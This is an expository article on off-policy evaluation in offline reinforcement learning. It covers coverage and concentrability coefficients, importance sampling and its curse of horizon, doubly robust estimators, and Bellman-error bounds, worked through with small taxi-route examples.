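# Coverage and concentrability conditions for evaluating policies from demonstrations

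## What does it mean to certify a policy from recorded behavior?

Off-policy evaluation is the problem of estimating how well a decision rule would perform when all the available data come from a different decision rule. It is part of offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns decision rules from a fixed dataset without trying anything out. This is useful when trials are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples, where the environment includes patients, users or students, and people are hard to simulate accurately. Whether the data can support an estimate depends mostly on coverage, the requirement that they contain the situations and actions the new rule would produce.

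Recorded behavior often comes without rewards. A log of taxi trips, for example, gives positions and turns but not how good each turn was. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, is a family of methods for inferring the missing rewards. As Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the input is a set of trajectories of states and actions, and the output is a reward function that explains them as the choices of someone pursuing that reward. A common algorithm starts from a guess at the reward, computes the behavior that the guess implies, compares it with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess until the two agree. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts this with behavior cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Learning a reward is attractive because it can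 be applied in places the expert has never been. However, more than one reward can explain the same behavior. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain it, since that makes every policy optimal.

An inferred reward can fit the demonstrations well. Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach in 2008 to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a holdout sample. Suppose a company computes the policy that maximizes such a reward and proposes to route its fleet that way. The new policy will differ from the drivers' habits, since otherwise there would be little reason to compute it. The 80% accuracy doesn't show how good this policy is by the true reward, the one the drivers were actually pursuing, because it was measured only on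 routes the drivers took.

### States, policies and occupancies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, … the environment is in a state s (a junction, a patient's condition), the decision maker takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with the transition probability P(s′|s,a), which depends on the current state and action alone. Each step also earns a reward R(s,a). The first state comes from a start distribution d_0. A policy π gives, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of each action. (Economists use "policy" for a tax or a subsidy; in reinforcement learning it always means a rule for acting.)

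A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total

J(π) = E[ R(s_0,a_0) + γ R(s_1,a_1) + γ² R(s_2,a_2) + … ],

with all actions drawn from π. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, because it sets the time scale over which future rewards still matter.

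The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in front makes the occupancies sum to one. Value and occupancy stand in a simple relation. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward; adding up over time first and over pairs afterwards gives

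J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) R(s,a).

A policy's value is thus a weighted average of rewards, scaled up by the horizon, and the policy enters only through the weights.

A made-up example with two states, a main road and a side street, shows how the weights arise. A car starts on the main road, where the driver can stay or turn off. Once it turns off, it stays on the side street forever. Let γ be 0.8, so 1−γ is 0.2. The demonstrator turns off with probability 0.01 at each step, so the car is still on the main road at step t with probability 0.99^t. The occupancy of the main road is 0.2 × Σ (0.8 × 0.99)^t = 0.2 / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.962, of which 99% is for staying and 1% for turning. A second policy turns off at step 0, so the main road has weight 0.2 and the side street has the remaining 0.8.

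| State and action | Demonstrator | Policy that turns off at once |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, stay | 0.952 | 0 |
| Main road, turn off | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| Side street, drive on | 0.038 | 0.8 |

The side street has about 21 times as much weight under the second policy as under the demonstrator. The largest such ratio is the concentrability coefficient, and most offline guarantees depend on it.

The data distribution d^D is the distribution of state-action pairs in the record; for demonstrations, it is the demonstrator's occupancy. The steps in a real trip depend on one another, but theorists commonly treat each recorded transition as an independent draw, with the pair (s,a) coming from d^D and the next state from P. Jiang and Xie adopt this as a standard simplification. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes such independently sampled data from data generated by running a policy, and under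 some sets of assumptions the difference determines whether any algorithm can succeed with a feasible amount of data.

### Predicting, evaluating and improving

Predicting the drivers' behavior, finding the right reward, and showing that a policy is good are three separate tasks, though they are easy to conflate.

Predicting the demonstrator's actions is a supervised learning problem. The analyst fits a rule to recorded state-action pairs and scores it by how often it matches the recorded actions in the recorded states. Rawat and Rust note that this does not require assuming the actions were optimal. A perfect copy has the same occupancy as the demonstrator, and therefore the same value under every reward, so imitation does not need a reward. But imitation does not estimate that value, and a copy cannot outperform the demonstrator.

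Off-policy evaluation proper means estimating J(π), the value of a fixed policy π other than the one that produced the recorded behavior. π can be good or bad, so an accurate estimate may be very low.

Offline policy optimization searches for a good policy, so its output is a policy rather than a number. Che measures success by suboptimality, the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy returned. Optimization can be less demanding than evaluation in one respect. Chen and colleagues observe that data on every state and action may be unnecessary when the aim is to identify a single near-optimal policy rather than evaluate all policies accurately. An algorithm could return an excellent policy without providing an accurate estimate of its value. The company with the taxi fleet has run a version of this search, using a reward it inferred, and now needs to evaluate the result.

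### Why held-out error works for classifiers

In ordinary supervised learning a good score on held-out data comes close to settling the matter. Jiang and Xie consider a classifier h, say one that labels photographs, with true error rate err(h). They test it on n fresh examples. The measured error is an average of n independent draws, each of them 0 or 1, from the same distribution that defines err(h). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from its mean, then gives with probability at least 1−δ

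|measured error − err(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.014. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible photographs or on how h works internally. If an analyst tests a million classifiers on the same examples and keeps the best, the margin grows only to 0.030, because adding up the million chances of failure changes 2/δ to 2,000,000/δ.

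The same argument would certify a policy if one could run it. Each run yields a discounted return between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and on the two-state road 10,000 runs would estimate J(π) to within 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 5. Off-policy evaluation is hard because the recorded data come from a different distribution than the policy's own runs would. The distribution depends on the policy because its action at one junction determines which junction the car reaches next, unlike a classifier's guess, which doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

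Suppose an estimate of the road's rewards is exact on the main road and wrong by 1 on the side street. Its average error is 0.038 over state-action pairs from the demonstrator's trips, which most people would call a good fit, but 0.8 over the pairs that the second policy visits. The resulting error in estimated value is 0.19 for the demonstrator and 4 for the second policy, out of a possible 5. Ten times as many held-out trips would measure the 0.038 more precisely but would not change the 0.8.

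Even this comparison makes held-out demonstrations look more informative than they are, because an analyst can compute the 0.038 only if the record contains true rewards. Without rewards, the only available score is the agreement between predicted and recorded actions. That score supports the claim that the model predicts this demonstrator, in the states this demonstrator meets, about as well as the score indicates. However, the sample size has to be the number of independent trips, because ten thousand steps from a hundred trips are closer to a hundred independent draws than to ten thousand.

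### What a certificate is

A certificate is a bound on a policy's value, computed from data, that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a procedure of this kind. It takes a confidence level 1−δ and a set of recorded trajectories, and returns a lower bound L on the value of a policy that nobody needs to have run, such that

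Pr( L ≤ J(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The procedure can also be run in reverse, taking a value that the policy must reach and returning the confidence that the policy reaches it. The probability is over the random draw of the data, so if one collected the data afresh many times, L would exceed the policy's true value in at most a fraction δ of the resulting datasets. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and one cannot detect the failure from L alone.

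A value estimate without a confidence bound is a weak basis for a decision. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that before executing a policy, the user needs a lower bound on its value at a confidence level set in advance, not just a high predicted value. Other methods bound the value from both sides, such as *CoinDICE* (2020), which derives the upper and lower bounds together.

A certificate can be valid but useless. When rewards are never negative, L = 0 is always a correct lower bound and requires no data. Thomas and colleagues got an even lower bound on the mountain car, a standard simulated control problem, when they used 100,000 trajectories from one policy to evaluate another. They had scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, and their estimates averaged 0.191, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. This bound was valid but extremely loose because the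 inequality depends on the possible range of the individual estimates, which could in principle be enormous. A bound they designed for such data gave 0.154, which a decision maker could use.

The definition above also assumes the policy is fixed before the data are collected. If an analyst searches many policies, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and computes a bound from the same data without accounting for the search, the bound no longer holds with its stated confidence. The analyst has to set data aside for the final test or correct for the search, as with the million classifiers. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, covers an algorithm that proposes the policy as well as testing it. The user chooses a floor and a level δ, and the algorithm returns a policy worth less than the floor with probability at most δ.

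### What each task requires of the record

The guarantees in this literature rest on records of different richness, and demonstrations are at the poor end.

| Task | What the analyst needs | Action probabilities of the recorded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting actions | States and actions | Unknown; the task is to estimate them |
| Evaluating a policy by reweighting trajectories | Whole trajectories with rewards | Known, in the basic method |
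| Evaluating a policy through value functions | Transitions (s, a, s′) with rewards | Not needed |
| Finding a good policy | Transitions, with rewards recorded or the reward function known | Needed only by some methods |
| Inferring a reward | States and actions, plus known or recorded transitions | Unknown |

The procedure of Thomas and colleagues requires the most information. Each trajectory must come with its rewards and a label for the policy that generated it, so that the analyst can look up how likely each recorded action was. This is realistic in their advertising example, where software picks the advertisement and a visitor's click counts as a reward of 1, but when the demonstrator is a person, such as a taxi driver, nobody records the probability of each action. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) lists the need for a known behavior policy among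 the drawbacks of typical reweighting methods. It instead collects all the value functions that are consistent with the data at a given confidence and reports the highest and lowest values among them. *CoinDICE* also works from an arbitrary data set, and it implicitly estimates the corrections between the data distribution and the target policy's distribution.

The missing rewards are the more serious gap. Chen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the learner knows the reward function exactly, and remark that unknown rewards add only moderate technical difficulty. This is reasonable in the offline setting they study, because a log can include a reward with each transition and an analyst can average out the noise, but a log of demonstrations contains no rewards.

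What an analyst can do is fill the empty column with an inferred reward, r̂, estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities from the recorded choices, and run any of the evaluation methods on the completed record. The resulting bound, if its other assumptions hold, is a bound on the policy's value as measured by r̂. By the formula that links value to occupancy, the true value differs from this by

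(1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) [ R(s,a) − r̂(s,a) ],

an average of the reward error over the pairs that the new policy visits, with weights that may be very unlike those of the demonstrations that produced r̂.

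## Can recorded trajectories be reweighted to evaluate another policy?

Importance sampling evaluates a new policy by weighting each recorded trajectory by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old one. Pollsters do much the same when they count young people more heavily because their sample has too few. The method needs true rewards and the probability of every recorded action, but no model of the environment. Precup, Sutton and Singh described it for reinforcement learning in 2000.

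Let π_D be the policy that produced the record, and suppose that every trajectory ends after H steps. (If the process never ends, one can cut it off at a small multiple of the effective horizon.) The probability that π_D produces the trajectory τ = (s_0, a_0, …, s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) is

Pr_D(τ) = d_0(s_0) π_D(a_0|s_0) P(s_1|s_0,a_0) π_D(a_1|s_1) P(s_2|s_1,a_1) ⋯ π_D(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1}).

Under the new policy π the formula is the same with π in place of π_D. When one divides the second probability by the first, the start distribution and the transition probabilities cancel, so the analyst doesn't have to know them. What remains is the weight

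W(τ) = Pr_π(τ) / Pr_D(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_D(a_t|s_t),

a product over the H steps. The estimate of J(π) is the average of W(τ)G(τ) over the n recorded trajectories, where G(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r_t is the discounted return.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws of the data equals the true value:

E_D[W G] = Σ_τ Pr_D(τ) · (Pr_π(τ)/Pr_D(τ)) · G(τ) = Σ_τ Pr_π(τ) G(τ) = J(π).

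The middle step works only if Pr_D(τ) > 0 for every trajectory that π can produce. A sufficient condition is that π_D(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0. If the condition fails, the sum on the right omits the trajectories that π_D never produces, and with non-negative rewards the estimate is too low on average. On the two-state road, the demonstrator turns off with probability 0.01 at each step. Evaluating the policy that turns off at once gives a weight of 100 to the 1% of trips that turned at step 0 and a weight of zero to the rest. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. If the demonstrator had never turned off, every weight, and so the estimate, would be zero, regardless of what the side street was worth.

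With human demonstrators, the analyst also has to estimate π_D, and the resulting errors in the ratios multiply across the steps of a trajectory. If each estimated ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is about 6.7 times its correct value.

### The curse of horizon

How many trajectories the method needs depends on how large the weights can get. Let C_A be the largest one-step ratio π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) over all states and actions. A product of H such ratios is at most C_A^H. The weights also average to one under π_D, and a non-negative quantity with mean one and maximum M has a mean square of at most M. The variance of W·G is therefore at most V_max² C_A^H, where V_max is the largest possible return. Jiang and Xie combine this with Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes account of the variance, and obtain with probability at least 1−δ, up to a constant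 factor,

|estimate − J(π)| ≤ V_max √( C_A^H log(1/δ) / n ).

Apart from C_A^H, this bound has the same form as the bound for a classifier. The two bounds are close when H = 1, and companies use importance sampling in these one-step problems, called contextual bandits. Some add a little randomness to their systems' choices so that the logs will be usable later. C_A is at most |A| if the logging policy picks uniformly among |A| actions, but it can be very large or infinite if the policy is nearly deterministic, as a habitual driver's is.

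The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of steps H, in proportion to C_A^H. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon and illustrate it with a problem that should be easy. The problem has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The recorded policy picks each action with probability ½, and the target policy always picks the first. Over 20 steps, a trajectory's weight is 2^20 (1,048,576) if all 20 recorded actions were the first one, and zero otherwise.

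Suppose the record has 10,000 trajectories and the first action always earns a reward of 1, so that without discounting the target policy is worth 20. The chance that at least one recorded trajectory consists of 20 first actions is just under 1%. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. With a single match, it is 1,048,576 × 20 / 10,000, or about 2,097. These estimates average out to 20, so the estimator is unbiased, but no single dataset of this size gives a usable answer. The record also contains 200,000 individual rewards, about 100,000 of them for the first action. Averaging those and multiplying by 20 gives the value almost exactly. The state-action ratio is only 2, because the first action makes up half the data and the target policy always takes it.

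The difference arises because importance sampling compares whole trajectories and ignores that they all pass through the same state. If a trajectory has the first action at step 15, that step is good evidence about the target policy even if the trajectory has the other action at step 3. But the ratio at step 3 is zero, so the product of ratios gives that evidence zero weight.

The bound stays small for policies close to the recorded one. If no action is more than 5% more likely under π than under π_D, then C_A^20 is at most 1.05^20, or about 2.65. In general, C_A has to be within about 1/H of one to keep the bound small, which excludes most policies of practical interest. The bound is also loose when two policies differ at only a few points. If a new route departs from the drivers' habits at only one junction, only one factor in the product changes, and the weight stays moderate however long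 the trip is.

### Weighted and doubly robust versions

Several refinements reduce the variance. The step-wise estimator multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later actions cannot affect that reward. In the two-action problem with 10,000 trajectories, about 5,000 contribute to the estimate of the first reward, about 10 contribute to the tenth, and most likely none contribute to the twentieth. Discounting shrinks the late terms, but each step's contribution to the variance is still 2γ² times the previous step's, so the contributions grow whenever γ is above 0.71.

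Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate is then a weighted average of observed returns and can't fall outside their range, so the estimate of 2,097 becomes 20. This introduces some bias, which vanishes as the data grow. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the step-wise weighted version as the most practical point estimator of this family. But weighting doesn't help when no recorded trajectory matches the evaluated policy, because the estimator then divides zero by zero. In the two-action problem, the analyst needs about 727,000 trajectories for an even chance of at least one match.

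The doubly robust estimator, which Jiang and Li extended from one-step problems to sequences, starts from a prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. Let Q̂(s,a) be a prediction of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and let V̂(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q̂(s,a). Writing ρ_t for the ratio at step t, one computes backwards from D_H = 0

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t ( r_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ),

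and averages D_0 over trajectories. Averaged over the recorded policy's choice of action, ρ_t Q̂(s_t,a_t) equals V̂(s_t). The two prediction terms therefore cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased however poor Q̂ is, provided the analyst knows the ratios and fitted Q̂ on separate data. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to step-wise importance sampling. If Q̂ is good, the term in brackets is small, and a large weight then multiplies a small number. On benchmark problems Jiang and Li found it much more accurate than the importance sampling baselines. The name refers to a further property, which matters when π_D is unknown. In the one-step case, if the analyst estimates both the ratios and the rewards, the estimate is still right with enough data as long as one of the two models is correctly specified.

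Even with a perfect Q̂, the variance still grows exponentially with the number of steps if the environment is random. Jiang and Li split the variance into parts due to the recorded policy's choice of actions, to state transitions and to rewards. A good Q̂ removes only the first part, and the other two are still multiplied by the squared product of ratios. Suppose that in the two-action problem each reward has independent noise with variance σ². With a perfect Q̂, the error at step t is the noise in that reward times the product of the ratios so far, and the mean square of that product is 2^{t+1}. Summing over 20 steps gives a variance of 2,097,150 σ²/n. Averaging the rewards for the first action and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate with a variance of about 40 σ²/n.

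Jiang and Li proved that in some settings their estimator's variance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator, so no other unbiased estimator could have lower variance there. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) derives a similar lower bound for estimating the whole distribution of returns, and concludes that no unbiased method can eliminate the difficulty that random transitions create. Under the paper's error bound, a badly wrong model could also make the doubly robust estimate worse than plain importance sampling.

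Confidence intervals have the same problem. Strict intervals are usually too wide to use, as on the mountain car, and Jiang and Li note that practitioners use normal approximations instead. These are risky when the weights are very uneven. In 99% of the two-action datasets, all 10,000 weighted returns are zero, so their sample variance is also zero, and a normal approximation gives a zero-width interval around an estimate of zero when the true value is 20.

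Another variant weights state-action pairs instead of trajectories. If w(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), then J(π) is the average of w(s,a)·r over recorded transitions, divided by 1−γ. In the two-action problem, w is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second, whatever the horizon. d^π is unknown, but an occupancy must balance, meaning that the share of time spent in a pair equals what comes from the start distribution plus γ times what flows in from other pairs. In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed searching for weights under which the reweighted data satisfy this balance, checked against a class of test functions. This avoids weights that grow exponentially with the horizon, but it requires assumptions about the functions involved and a record that contains the state.

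### When the record does not contain the state

A taxi log may record the car's position but not the traffic. An earlier jam can affect how soon the car gets through the next junction, and the earlier part of the trip contains information about the jam that the current position does not. The analyst can restore the Markov property by treating the entire history of observations and actions as the state.

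This brings back the product of ratios, because dividing a history's probability under π by its probability under π_D cancels the environment's part as before and leaves Π_t π(a_t|h_t)/π_D(a_t|h_t), where h_t is the history at step t. The state-action ratio is now the same as the trajectory weight. Different trajectories never reach the same history, so their data can't be pooled, and Jiang and Xie conclude that most methods based on state coverage lose their advantage over importance sampling. Some recent work obtains guarantees under other coverage conditions designed for partially observed environments. Without such extra structure, an analyst needs trajectory coverage, meaning a bounded ratio Pr_π(τ)/Pr_D(τ).

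Importance sampling remains valid here as long as the recorded policy acted only on information in the log. Human demonstrators often act on information that the log omits. Suppose the main road is jammed on half of all days, and a driver who can see the jam turns off on exactly those days. If the log doesn't record the jams, the driver appears to turn off at random with probability ½. An analyst evaluating the policy "always turn off" gives those trips a weight of 2 and gets the value of turning off on jammed days, which may be far from its value on an average day. More data won't correct this error. Researchers call the problem confounding and address it with tools from causal inference.

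### One verdict per trajectory

Many datasets also contain only one label for a whole trajectory, such as whether a patient recovered or whether a checker accepted a proof. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, asked when an algorithm can find a good policy from such labels without trajectory coverage.

It can if the label is, on average, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Their algorithm fits a per-step reward function whose sums predict the labels, then optimizes a policy cautiously against it. With H undiscounted steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best from on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithms, where C is the largest state-action ratio for the best policy at any step. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε². The known lower bound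 when every step has its own recorded reward is H³/ε², so they attribute one extra factor of H to having only the total. For a 20-step problem, that factor is 20, compared with about a million for the trajectory weight.

The picture changes if the label records only whether every step succeeded. In Ren and Xie's construction the state is just the step number, there are two actions, and at each step one of them is correct. A trajectory gets the label 1 if all H actions were correct and 0 otherwise. The recorded policy chooses at random. The best policy takes the correct action at every step, so its state-action ratio is 2, but its trajectory ratio is 2^H. Two candidate sequences of correct actions give identical labels unless one of those exact sequences occurs in the record, and each recorded trajectory has a chance of only 2 × 2^−H of being one of them. It follows that for any algorithm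 there is some correct sequence for which the expected shortfall is at least

¼ ( 1 − n·2^{1−H} ),

on a scale where the best policy is worth 1. Bringing the shortfall below ⅛ requires more than 2^{H−2} trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps.

Coverage of states and actions is nearly ideal in this example, and the transitions are deterministic. If the record had a reward for each step, a single trajectory would be enough, since each reward would show whether that step's action was correct. Evaluating one fixed policy is no easier than finding the best. A policy that plays a particular sequence is worth either 1 or 0, and if neither that sequence nor a successful one occurs in the record, all the labels are zero whichever value the policy has. The difficulty depends on the recorded trajectories almost never succeeding. Random behavior completes 20 steps about once in a million attempts,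 and a competent demonstrator would do much better.

Other rules for combining rewards lie between the sum and the all-success label, and Ren and Xie use two coefficients to measure how difficult a rule is. The first, κ, compares the difference between two per-step reward functions with the difference between the labels they produce. A large κ means that quite different rewards yield almost the same labels. For the all-success rule, κ is at least H·2^{H−1}, which is more than ten million at 20 steps. The second, χ, measures how far differences in reward shrink in the backward recursion that the algorithm uses for planning, and it equals 1 for sums. The required number of trajectories is polynomial in the horizon, κ and χ for rules that satisfy some regularity conditions. One of these conditions is that the combined outcome is linear in what the remaining steps will yield.

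Some natural rules don't meet these conditions. One labels a trajectory with the sum of its rewards up to and including the first that is zero or negative. A trajectory with rewards 1, 1, −1 and then anything at all gets a label of 1, as does one with ten rewards of 0.1, even though the first contains a failure at step three and the second contains none.

Ren and Xie also cover comparisons, where a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. They assume that the probability of preferring one follows a logistic curve in the difference between the two returns, and obtain the same dependence on horizon and coverage as for sums, multiplied by a constant that depends on the curve. The constant can be very large when the curve is steep, because once two returns differ by a lot, the person's answer is almost certain and carries little information about the size of the difference. For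 returns between 0 and 20, it multiplies the number of trajectories in their bound by about 970 million at a steepness of 1 and by about 4,000 at a steepness of 1/20. These are upper bounds, so steep comparisons may not need that much data, but the guarantee is practical only when people remain somewhat unsure even between the best and the worst trajectories.

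## How does coverage turn error on the data into error under another policy?

Value-function methods avoid the exponential weights of importance sampling by pooling data from all trajectories that pass through the same state. The value function of a policy, Q^π(s,a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Its average over the start distribution and π's first action is J(π). The analyst doesn't have Q^π, only a candidate function f fitted to recorded transitions, and estimates the policy's value by

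J_f(π) = E[ f(s_0,π) ],

where s_0 comes from the start distribution and f(s,π) is the average of f(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s. The derivation that Jiang and Xie give for the error of this estimate needs only recorded transitions with rewards, without action probabilities or whole trajectories.

### The value error is an average Bellman error

For any f, the one-step prediction is the reward plus the discounted value that f assigns to the next state:

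(T^π f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ f(s′,π) | s,a ].

The Bellman error b_f(s,a) = f(s,a) − (T^π f)(s,a) measures how far f is from agreeing with its own prediction. Q^π is the only function whose Bellman error is zero everywhere. For every other f, the error in the estimated value is

J_f(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) E_{d^π}[ b_f ].

To see why, let π run and add up the discounted Bellman errors along the way:

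Σ_t γ^t E[ f(s_t,a_t) − r_t − γ f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) ].

The value f(s_1,a_1) appears twice, with a factor of −γ in the term for t = 0 and +γ in the term for t = 1, so it cancels, as do the values at every later step. Only f(s_0,a_0) and the discounted rewards remain, and their expected difference is J_f(π) − J(π). By the definition of occupancy, the same sum equals the average of b_f under d^π, divided by 1−γ. Because of this cancellation, researchers call the identity Bellman error telescoping. It holds for any f and requires no assumption about the data.

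In the two-state road with γ = 0.8, suppose turning off and driving on the side street earn nothing, but the analyst believes the side street pays 1 per step. The candidate f is then 5 on the side street and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for turning off. The one-step prediction on the side street is 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the Bellman error there is 1.

| State and action | Share of data | Share under policy that turns off at once | Ratio | Bellman error |
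|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, stay | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road, turn off | 0.010 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Side street, drive on | 0.038 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 1 |

The average Bellman error under the new policy is 0.8, and dividing by 0.2 gives 4. This equals the error in the estimated value, since J_f(π) is 4 and J(π) is 0. Here f comes from a wrong reward but correct transitions, so the Bellman error is the error in the reward.

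An older inequality bounds the largest error of f over all state-action pairs by the largest Bellman error divided by 1−γ. This bound is of little use in large state spaces, where fitting a function to data controls its average error but gives almost no guarantee about the worst state. The telescoping identity replaces the maximum with an average, but that average is taken under the new policy.

### Changing the distribution

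The analyst can average the Bellman error only over recorded pairs. A plain average isn't enough, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the data and fail to cancel under π. If b_f is +1 on half of the data and −1 on the other half, its average is zero, but a policy that visits only the first half has an average error of 1. Squaring removes the cancellation. For any function b,

E_{d^π}[b²] = Σ d^D(s,a) · (d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a)) · b(s,a)² ≤ C_π E_{d^D}[b²],

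because no ratio in the sum exceeds the concentrability coefficient C_π. The terms have to be non-negative for this step, since otherwise raising a weight to its maximum could make the sum smaller.

Suppose f has a Bellman error of 1 on 0.1% of the data and no error elsewhere. Its mean squared Bellman error is only 0.001 on the data, but it is 1 under a policy that spends all its time in that 0.1%. The ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution there is 1,000, so the inequality holds with equality.

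Combining this with the telescoping identity gives

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1/(1−γ)) E_{d^π}[ |b_f| ]

≤ (1/(1−γ)) √( E_{d^π}[ b_f² ] )

≤ (1/(1−γ)) √( C_π E_{d^D}[ b_f² ] ).

The absolute value in the first line ignores any cancellation between positive and negative errors under π. The second line holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square. The third line changes the distribution from π's to the data's. In the road example, the mean squared Bellman error on the data is 0.038 and C_π is 20.8, so the bound is about 4.5, compared with an actual error of 4.

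It remains to find an f whose squared Bellman error on the data is small. If F is a finite class of candidates and satisfies conditions described below, n independent transitions suffice to find one with E_{d^D}[b_f²] of order V_max² log(|F|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1−δ. Up to a constant factor, the final bound is therefore

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ (V_max/(1−γ)) √( C_π log(|F|/δ) / n ).

The number of transitions needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C_π. In the road example, returns lie between 0 and 5. With a million transitions, a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and the constant set to one, the bound is 0.47 for the policy that turns off at once. For a policy with a coefficient of 1,000, it would be 3.2, which rules out very little in that range. C_π is only 2 in the problem with one state and two actions where importance sampling failed.

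The bound gives a numerical guarantee only if someone supplies a value for C_π, which depends on d^π and therefore on transition probabilities that the analyst usually doesn't know. The bound also applies only to J(π), the policy's overall value. Errors can cancel across states, so f may be wrong at many junctions even when its estimate of J(π) is accurate.

### Measuring the Bellman error from single transitions

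Choosing f to minimize the average of ( f(s,a) − r − γ f(s′,π) )² over the recorded transitions can give the wrong function when transitions are random, even with unlimited data. The average equals the mean squared Bellman error plus γ² times the mean variance of f(s′,π) given the current state-action pair, so it penalizes f for assigning different values to next states whose values do differ.

Suppose a junction leads with equal probability to a fast street, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or a slow street, which gives none. The junction itself gives no reward. With γ = 0.8, the true values are 5 for the fast street, 0 for the slow street and 2 for the junction. Half of the transitions in the data start at the junction and a quarter on each street. For each transition, compare the value of the current state with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Under the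 true value function, the squared difference at the junction is (2 − 4)² = 4 when the fast street follows and (2 − 0)² = 4 when the slow street follows. It is zero on both streets, so the average is 2. A false candidate assigns 2.5 to both streets and 2 to the junction. Its squared difference is zero at the junction and 0.25 on each street, so the average is only 0.125. Minimizing the average squared difference therefore selects the false candidate over the true value function, even though the candidate assigns the same value to both streets.

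Baird, who identified this problem in 1995, proposed drawing two independent next states from each pair, which researchers call double sampling. It works in a simulator, but a log records only what happened once. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos suggested another remedy in 2008, and it is the basis of the version of Bellman residual minimization that Jiang and Xie analyze. For each candidate f, a second function g, drawn from a class G, predicts r + γ f(s′,π) from (s,a) as well as possible. The squared error that g can't remove is the noise in the transitions, and the algorithm subtracts it:

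estimated squared Bellman error of f = average of ( f(s,a) − r − γ f(s′,π) )² − min over g of the average of ( g(s,a) − r − γ f(s′,π) )².

At the junction, the best g for the true value function predicts 2 and leaves an average error of 2, so the estimate is 2 − 2 = 0. For the false candidate, the best g predicts 3 on the fast street and 2 on the slow one, which leaves no error, so the estimate stays at 0.125. The true function now has the smaller estimate, so the algorithm selects it. If the class F contains Q^π, the selected f can't have a larger estimated error than Q^π, whose real Bellman error is zero, and this is how the procedure provides the small squared error on the data.

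Fitted Q evaluation also estimates Q^π, but by repeated regression. It starts from any f_0 in F, and in round k it fits f_k to the targets r + γ f_{k−1}(s′,π) by least squares. With known transitions and no restriction on the functions, each round would shrink the distance between f and Q^π by a factor of γ. Practitioners favor such algorithms because each round is an ordinary regression, whereas Bellman residual minimization has to search over f while re-optimizing a second function g for each candidate f.

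### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Realizability, the assumption that the function class contains the true function, is usually enough for supervised learning. Fitted Q evaluation can diverge even when realizability holds. Jiang and Xie credit this observation to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) and stress that divergence can occur even with infinite data, exact optimization and a class with one parameter.

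A small example has two states, A and B, and one action. A leads to B, B leads to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The candidate functions are f(A) = w, f(B) = 2w, where w is any number, and they include the true values at w = 0. Half of the data comes from each state, and γ is 0.9. If the current estimate is w, both regression targets are 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and the least-squares fit is 1.08w. Each round moves a nonzero w 8% further from zero, so after 100 rounds it has grown about 2,200-fold. This happens despite good coverage, since a process that starts in A has a concentrability coefficient of only 1.8.

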